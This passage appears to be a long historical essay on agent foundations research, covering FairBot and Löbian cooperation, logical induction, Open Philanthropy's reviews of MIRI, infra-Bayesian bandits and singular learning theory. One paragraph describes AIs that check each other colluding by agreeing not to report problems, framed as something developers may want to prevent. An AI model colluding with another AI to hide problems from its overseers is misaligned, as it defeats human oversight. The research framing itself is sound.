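□A → B    and    □B → A
```

Any proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, so it also proves

```
□(A and B) → (A and B)
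```

This is the assumption in Löb's theorem, so Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had discovered this result before the workshop. The two FairBots still cooperate if they use different programming languages, or even somewhat different formal theories. They are also in program equilibrium, because if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot will defect too, and the player who switched will get at most 0.

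FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and score 3 points. To avoid this loss, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. This second proof may use an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

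Barasz and colleagues justify defecting against CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something worse and doesn't, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. No program can do best against every opponent, since an opponent can always punish a program for some arbitrary feature of its code.

### Limited proof searches and a machine-checked version

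FairBot as defined can't be run, because it has to search through infinitely many proofs. A realistic version would stop after checking all proofs of up to k characters. If k is tiny, two such programs find no proof and both defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough, though how large is still an open question. The result is surprising because a proof that a program finds a short proof seems likely to be longer than the short proof itself.

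The same reasoning can lead to defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that, for large k, two CupodBots find such a proof and therefore defect. Most people would guess that they find no proof and cooperate, since CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with cooperation and defection swapped.

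They left open what happens when the length-limited FairBot plays CupodBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this for a specific proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's, so the two programs must choose opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

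Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Earlier work in Lean had covered only programs with unlimited proof searches. Their code has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI agents over two months. Some match-ups are still unsolved because FairBot would have to prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search of the same length fails, and nobody knows whether proofs that short exist.

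They are also more wary of cooperation. Some safety methods use one AI to check another, and two AIs that cooperate might agree not to report anything. In their experiments, programs that knew more about each other generally cooperated more, which suggests that developers may want to limit what such AIs can learn about one another. The experiments used only eight simple programs, so they are weak evidence about real AI systems. But they give the FairBot result a more practical use than it had in 2014, as a model of cooperation that developers might want to prevent.

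### The 2014 agenda

Successors and cooperation were two parts of a longer list. The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein covers six topics, which roughly ask:

- **Realistic world-models:** How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself?
- **Decision theory:** How should an agent work out what would happen if it chose differently, when its choice is the output of a fixed program?
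- **Logical uncertainty:** How should it assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that it hasn't proved?
- **Vingean reflection:** How can it trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail?
- **Error tolerance:** How can its developers make sure that they can still correct it if they have made a mistake?
- **Value specification:** How can it learn what people want?

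According to Bourgon, MIRI made more progress than it had expected on the first and third questions in 2015, and less on error tolerance. One advance was the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random, and it lets an agent reason about others as powerful as itself. MIRI also found two methods for logical uncertainty. They seemed incompatible until logical induction combined their strengths in 2016.

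### "Every line of investigation has to start somewhere"

Most of this work assumes agents that act on formal proofs, and nobody was building AI that way. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that perfectly reliable exchange of source code was artificial and that even the length-limited programs might need impossibly long computations. They claimed only to have shown that such cooperation was possible.

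A commenter on the tiling paper's announcement argued that a self-improving AI could be modeled in many ways, using the Chinese economy, for example, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. If the proof-based model was one of, say, ten billion equally plausible ones, work on it would almost certainly prove irrelevant. The commenter thought it better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile to help thoughtful people into positions of influence.

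Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". His main defence was the argument from chess on an unlimited computer. He also argued, more modestly, that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then say exactly what is wrong with it. He said a list of five important properties the model lacked would by itself make the paper worthwhile.

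The commenter was right about the form AI would take. Today's systems are trained networks, and developers test them to decide whether to replace one with another. Yudkowsky's modest argument has held up better. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though this alone didn't show that such agents could trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport developed the idea in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which sketched results for agents that maximise expected utility. Criticism of the first model did lead to a more realistic one, but it took twelve years, and the new agents are still idealised.

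## Logical induction and the end of MIRI's research team, 2016–2024

MIRI listed six topics on its 2014 agenda and made the most progress on logical uncertainty, the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The result was a theory called logical induction, which impressed people who had thought little of MIRI's earlier work, but the research team still broke up.

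### The 87,653rd digit of pi

You could work out the 87,653rd digit of pi by calculation alone, unlike the result of a coin toss you didn't see. Until you've calculated the digit, it seems reasonable to give a probability of 10% to its being a 7.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

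Logical induction mattered to MIRI because the hypothetical agents it studied reason about programs, including their successors and each other. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available.

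### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner sets a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

Meanwhile, a slow process adds theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters.

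A *trader* is a program that each day produces orders to buy and sell. The orders can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

It's hard to say how well a trader is doing while most of its sentences are unsettled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every *plausible world*, meaning every way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list so far true. In a plausible world W,

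```
worth(n, W) = cash after day n
              + $1 for each share it owns that is true in W
              − $1 for each share it has sold that is true in W
```

A trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed limit, on any day and in any world plausible on that day, but its possible profits are unlimited. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

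A trader can profit from a sentence that nobody proves. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If "φ or ψ" then appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever settled.

The definition adapts an old argument for probability theory, which says that your beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could sell you a set of bets that is sure to lose. Taken literally, this means that anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics is irrational, because the bookmaker only has to know one theorem that they don't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker's computing power.

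### Thirty cents for a ten-cent share

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿ-th digit of pi is a 7", so that the sequence covers the 10th digit, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. These sentences are short, but finding the digits seems to take time that grows exponentially with n. Consecutive digits don't quite work as an example, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so efficient traders could compute the answers themselves. The example also assumes that 7s make up 10% of the chosen digits, and 10% of any subsequence that an efficient trader could pick out. The theorem doesn't prove this assumption.

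Suppose the market keeps pricing φₙ at 30 cents on day n. A trader sells one share, waits until the list settles the digit, pays out $1 if the digit is a 7, and then sells another. On average it makes 20 cents a share, so after 1,000 sales it has taken in $300 and paid out about $100.

The trader has to wait for each share to settle before selling another. If it sold a share every day, it might have 1,000 unsettled shares at once. It would then be down $700 in a world where all those digits are 7s, and that world remains plausible until the list rules it out. With one unsettled share at a time, it has at most 70 cents at stake. It could still lose money if the digits started with an unlucky run of 7s, but only a limited amount, because the frequency of 7s approaches 10%.

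This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't have such prices. A price of 11 cents is ruled out for the same reason, since the trader would still make a cent a share. If the price were 9 cents, another trader could exploit the market by buying. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the list settles a digit, the price of that digit's sentence goes to $1 or $0.

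Neither the argument nor the theorem gives a date by which any of this happens. If the list takes 10ⁿ days to settle φₙ, a trader that sells its first share on day 1 can sell its second on day 10 and its third on day ten billion. It can't sell its fourth until the day whose number is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A cleverer trader could correct the prices sooner.

### How the algorithm sets prices

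Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition. It lists every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and each day it takes one more trader into account. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.

The algorithm then combines these copies into one trader, the *trading firm*. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it would get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits.

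What remains is to find prices at which the firm can't make money. Consider this adjustment, which keeps every price between $0 and $1:

```
new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the firm would buy
```

The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if the price is zero, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all days. So the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

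Continuity also handles sentences about their own probability, which were the difficult cases for MIRI's theorem of November 2012. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 80 cents." A trader that bought χ below 80 cents and sold it otherwise would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price. As n grows, the price of χ approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 80 it will fall on.

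Garrabrant and colleagues do not state the algorithm's running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The algorithm is certainly very slow. To check one set of prices, it goes through every way of making the relevant sentences true or false, which is 2^k combinations for k sentences.

No algorithm can calculate a deadline by which a logical inductor will recognise a given theorem, either. If you could calculate, for each provable sentence, a day after which its price would stay within a given distance of $1, you could test whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

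The polynomial limit on traders is fairly arbitrary. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that a logical inductor's prices on a very sparse sequence of days, whose numbers grow doubly exponentially, form a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit.

### What follows from the definition

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 things people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, by being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. This is a good reason to think the definition captures something real.

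Most of the proofs establish a property by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of each sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability.

A logical inductor can assign accurate probabilities to statements long before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once, and the only way to prove it for input n is to run the program. The logical inductor still learns the pattern. For large n, it assigns a probability close to 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the program would take to run.

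Logical inductors are also calibrated. About 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that this fraction settles down, which it may not. If a billion sentences in a row depend on the same unknown digit, 50 cents is a sensible price for each, but they are either all true or all false.

The property of logical inductors closest to MIRI's original worries is trust in their own future beliefs. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it already gives φ at least about 95%. Löb's theorem had stopped proof-based agents from trusting their own proofs in general, but a logical inductor can trust itself without contradiction. However, this self-trust result covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor also needs to know what the successor will do.

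These guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. You could set every price to zero for the first billion days and the theorems would still hold. An AI system has to act on a particular day, and you can't tell from the definition alone whether its beliefs can be trusted when it acts.

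A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, even about which sentences to think about. One obstacle to using it to make them is reasoning about things that are logically impossible. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any statement follows logically from assuming it is false. An agent faces the same difficulty when it considers what would happen if it chose differently. Logical inductors may handle such questions sensibly before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it.

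They called the theory "ultimately impractical". They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of ideal prediction, which shares its basic idea with many practical methods that pool the forecasts of several models. They hoped logical induction would inspire practical methods in the same way.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had become interested in AI risk, tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered among its best. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the four written results among themselves, with two advisors reading each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make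 AI safer. Then the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

They concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, equivalent to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in HOL, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000.

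The review had an important gap because no outside expert assessed logical induction, the fifth result. MIRI had not yet written it up, but Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that was right, their opinion of the papers was weak evidence about MIRI's progress.

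The advisors' doubts about relevance were more damaging. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely, which makes the criticism stronger. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of relevance tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

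The paper on logical induction came out that September and was discussed on Aaronson's blog and the n-Category Café, a blog popular with mathematicians. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes this largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance about the value of MIRI's research. But Open Philanthropy now had a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable, and it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

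### Agents inside the world

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant gathered MIRI's open problems into *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated posts. A real agent, unlike the one in Legg and Hutter's score, is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and is made of parts that might work against each other.

One of their examples is an agent that knows its own code and must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It takes whichever note it can prove will leave it better off. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing, it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then true, but only because logicians count any "if" statement as true when its first half is false. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent may therefore take the $5 because of a valid proof.

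*Embedded Agency* mostly explains why such problems are hard. Garrabrant's *finite factored sets*, from 2021, are more technical. They provide a way to infer which of two variables came first using only a table of how often their values occur together.

Suppose X is 1 with probability 30%, and Y is a copy of X that comes out wrong 10% of the time. The correlation between X and Y doesn't show which is the copy. Let E be 1 when X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. E is independent of X, because the error rate is 10% whatever X is. But the error rate is about 21% when Y is 1 and only about 5% when Y is 0, so E isn't independent of Y. This suggests that X and E are the basic variables and Y is made from them, so X came first.

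In Garrabrant's general theory, *factors* work like coordinates, with exactly one outcome for each combination of their values. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the example, the history of X is just X, and that of Y is X and E. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

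Pearl's earlier theory of cause and effect starts from a given list of variables, and a list of only X and Y would not have been enough to tell cause from effect. Garrabrant's theory includes every variable that can be defined from the data, which suits an agent that has to find its own concepts. It still assumes that there are a finite number of outcomes and that the independences in the data aren't coincidences.

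### From secret research to politics

By then agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main activity. According to *Ask MIRI Anything* (2016), half the research team had started on a separate machine-learning agenda that year. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says the institute concentrated on new, "engineering-heavy" research directions from 2017 to 2020.

Outsiders know little about that work. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. He worried that a better understanding of AI might help other people build dangerous systems sooner, and he expected researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. The policy also meant that nobody outside MIRI could correct mistakes in the unpublished results or build on them. MIRI still published some agent foundations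 work, including finite factored sets.

At the end of 2020 Bourgon reported that the directions begun in 2017 had largely failed. Progress had been slower than MIRI had hoped, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough confidence in the work to keep it as the main effort. This assessment applied to the private engineering research, not to logical induction or embedded agency. Other researchers could learn very little from the failure because so little of the work was public.

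MIRI spent the next few years looking for a better plan, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priority. Stewart (2024) explains in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. The goal of its communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide. MIRI hired communications staff and started a team to work on the technical side of regulation.

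The agent foundations researchers left MIRI in the middle of that year. In August Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy, and asked for funding to continue the research independently. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat reunited in 2026 in a new team with Gillen. Gillen thinks the questions are worth pursuing partly out of curiosity, and that without curiosity researchers too easily drift away from the deepest confusions.

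## Two learning-theory agendas and how others join them, 2018–2026

Logical induction left open how an agent should act and how long it would take to learn anything. Vanessa Kosoy took up both questions using learning theory. She had worked in software engineering for over 15 years (Filan 2021, AXRP podcast interview) and was then a research associate at MIRI. She published a "learning-theoretic agenda" in 2018 and now leads research at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

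Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer then at the University of Melbourne, started instead with the neural networks that engineers already train. He studied them using singular learning theory, Watanabe's theory of models with redundant weights.

Each agenda depended heavily on one person's ideas, and newcomers mostly had to learn them from that person or a close colleague. By spring 2026 about 20 people worked at Timaeus, the organisation built around Murfet's agenda, while Kosoy was still short of collaborators.

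### Regret and nonrealizability

Learning theorists often study a game called a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner picks one of several arms and gets a reward. *Regret* is the reward the learner misses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 per round and the learner collects 570 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 600 − 570 = 30. Good algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

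Most of these guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a simple example of what goes wrong otherwise. In one world, action A leads to a high reward forever and action B to a low one, and in another world the rewards are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, so no algorithm has low regret in both.

The guarantees usually also assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true description of its world. When they don't, the situation is called *nonrealizable*, which must be normal for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Other agents make the problem worse, because two agents that simulate each other can get stuck in an endless loop, like the programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

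A Bayesian learner can do badly here. Suppose it believes that an arm pays out either 30% or 60% of the time. An opponent who controls the arm lets it pay out on 600 of the first 1,000 rounds and then never again. By round 1,000 the learner is so sure of the 60% hypothesis that it needs about 343 losses in a row before it finds 30% more likely. It never considers that the arm has stopped paying out, because that isn't one of its hypotheses.

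The usual remedy is to require only that the learner do about as well as the best of some fixed set of strategies. But in reinforcement learning, where actions affect what the learner sees later, this usually takes an impractical amount of data, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

### Choosing by the worst case

Kosoy instead lets hypotheses be incomplete. In 2020 she and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. Philosophers and economists had studied such sets for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares one to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent finds the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, then picks the option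 where that value is highest.

Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.5. Arm B's average reward is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the agent doesn't know what determines it or whether it will change from round to round. A Bayesian agent has to choose a probability distribution over that range. If it chooses a uniform one, B's expected reward is 0.6, so it picks B. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and picks A.

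Regret needs a new definition to match:

```
value of an arm = lowest average reward the true hypothesis allows for it
V*              = value of the best arm
regret          = T × V* − expected total reward over T rounds
```

Here V* is 0.5, so an agent that always picks A has no regret, even if B would have yielded 0.9 every time. This guarantee is much weaker than the ordinary one.

So far the agent has had nothing to learn. Now suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that B pays between 0.6 and 0.9. The standard approach is to be optimistic and try B. If B pays out 40% of the time, the agent will win about 40 in 100 rounds, far below the 60 or more that the second hypothesis predicts. It can then drop that hypothesis and switch to A, having lost about 10 compared with playing A throughout. If B pays out 70% of the time, the agent may never find out which hypothesis is true, but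 it doesn't need to, because it is already earning more than 0.5 per round.

A known defect of sets of probabilities is that they can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. In one example, a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays $1 if a ball drawn from the urn is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3. Another pays $1 if it is red or yellow, which has probability only 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent chooses the first bet and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes's rule, the worst-case probability is now 0 for black, because there may be no black balls, and 1/3 for red, so the agent now prefers the second bet.

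The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording, for each distribution, what the agent would have won in the cases it has now ruled out. If there are no black balls, the first bet has lost, but it had a 2/3 chance of winning on a yellow ball. Counting that chance, the first bet is still worth 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### A theorem about robust bandits

Kosoy applied these ideas to bandits in a master's thesis. One example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights. The total number of trips from a suburb to the beach or the cinema is stable on average, but nobody can predict how many drivers will go to each, and drivers may react to the lights. Kosoy found an algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online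 Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy 2025) extended the approach to a broader class of problems that includes some reinforcement learning. Neither work showed that the algorithms could run in a reasonable time.

Kosoy and Pathak did this for one special case in October 2026. In their setting, arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, each of any finite dimension, and the reward is a known linear function of x and y. A hypothesis is a set of equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, that the average outcome must satisfy. In every round, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that satisfies the true hypothesis, and the learner sees the outcome. Every arm must have at least one possible average outcome. There is also a number S, between 0 and 1, that measures how far the equations' solutions stay from merely grazing the edge of the outcome ball. Their theorem is:

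*There is an algorithm that, for every number of rounds T and every true hypothesis in this class, runs in time polynomial in T and the length of the problem's description, and has regret at most √T times a factor that is polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of rewards, and logarithmic in T.*

Apart from the logarithms, no algorithm can improve on √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have that limit.

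The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid that summarises the outcomes observed from each arm. It picks the arm that looks best under an optimistic reading of this summary, and plays it until the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the ellipsoid. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a determinant that can't grow very large, so there are only about log T enlargements. Directions that the adversary never uses stay unexplored, which does no harm, as in the example where B yielded 0.7.

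Kosoy and Pathak's first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, that reduces regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

The theorem is narrow, and Kosoy and Pathak proved that it would be difficult to widen. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This is a serious limitation because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. With a simplex, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. They also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. The theorem is also limited to bandits,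 which offer the same arms under the same rules in every round, so the learner faces no traps and has no long plans to make.

### The first infra-Bayesian agents

Programmers first built working infra-Bayesian agents in 2026. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a game with two arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 when pulling the better arm. The agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky.

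| Worlds in the test | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gave it about a hundred times the median regret of the Bayesian. The experiment is a weak test of nonrealizability, since both kinds of agent had the risky world among their hypotheses from the start.

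Aryal and colleagues also tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns an average of 10α dollars and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so leaving the dollar is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice both above and below that threshold. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested how it makes decisions, not how it learns.

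### How the agenda would reach alignment

Kosoy's general argument is that every basic question about agency matters to alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it for reasons its designers don't understand is probably misaligned. Because this argument applies to every such question, it doesn't help anyone decide which to study first.

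There is also a specific plan, which Kosoy now calls *computational superimitation*. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. find all the computations that count as agents;
2. pick out its user, for instance as the agent with the tightest loop of cause and effect with the AI when it starts up;
3. work out what the user wants from how the user would act in all sorts of situations;
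4. choose the plan that does best by those wants, averaged over the hypotheses.

The AI would learn only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by manipulating them into wanting something easier.

Nobody knows how to carry out the first three steps, and the bandit theorems don't supply any of them. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its goals, which would help with step 3. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that you can change an agent's goals in situations it never enters without changing anything it does. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. She describes the plan as informal, and in 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

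### Singular learning theory

Murfet's programme is about why training produces one network and not another that fits the data equally well. In textbook statistics, the loss (the measure of a model's error) has a single lowest point with a bowl around it. A neural network usually has whole curves or surfaces of equally good weights, and their shape affects which solution a learner finds. Watanabe's main formula describes this effect for a Bayesian learner:

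```
F ≈ n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n
```

F is the *free energy* of a region of possible weights, and the learner assigns more probability to regions with lower F. The number of data points is n, and L is the average loss per data point at the best weights in the region. The *learning coefficient* λ measures the solution's effective complexity, and m, a whole number, is the multiplicity of λ. The omitted terms stay bounded as n grows.

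A regular model with two parameters a and b might have loss a² + b². Its learning coefficient is half the number of parameters, so λ = 1, and m = 1. Compare a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the right output is always 0. Its loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a million data points and natural logarithms, the formula gives:

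| Loss | λ log n | (m − 1) log log n | Complexity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |
| a²b² | 6.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

The difference is about 9.5, so if both fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner favours the singular solution by a factor of e^9.5, or roughly 14,000.

This is because the singular case has far more nearly perfect weights. The points where a² + b² is below one millionth form a disc with an area of about 0.000003. In the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the points where a²b² is below one millionth form a thin cross with an area of about 0.03, which is ten thousand times larger.

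The formula also predicts that a learner can switch from a simpler solution to a better-fitting one as data accumulates. Suppose the regular solution fits slightly better than the simpler singular one, by 0.0001 per data point. With 10,000 data points that advantage totals only 1, much less than the regular solution's extra complexity penalty, so the learner favours the singular solution. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of data points, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the regular solution takes over at about 80,000 data points. Murfet and his colleagues hoped to find similar transitions in real networks, where a transition might show that a network has started to work in a new way even if its test score hardly changes. *You Are What You Eat (2025)*, a position paper from this programme, argues that alignment requires understanding how training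 data shapes the structures inside a model.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They let the weights move randomly near their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average. If the loss barely rises, many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, and λ is low.

Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues used this method in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a language model with about 3 million weights for 50,000 steps and divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned longer common phrases. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, it developed components that look back at the previous fragment, and the estimate of λ fell slightly even though the loss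 was still improving. By step 17,000, it had other components that used the earlier ones to continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, they help predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

This is decent evidence that the estimate tracks real changes inside a network. But researchers already knew about these components and how to look for them. Finding an unfamiliar mechanism, such as a hidden goal in a large model, would be much harder. The estimate also depends on the settings of the random walk, and the gap between Bayesian learners and gradient descent remains.

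By 2026 the programme was working on influencing training as well as observing it. A Timaeus job advertisement from that spring describes two methods. *Spectroscopy* looks for structure in a network by measuring *susceptibilities*, which are roughly how strongly the network's parts respond to small changes in the training data. *Patterning* does the reverse, working out which data to emphasise to get a desired structure. If patterning works on large models, it would be a fairly direct way to use the mathematics to make training safer.

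### What a newcomer had to do

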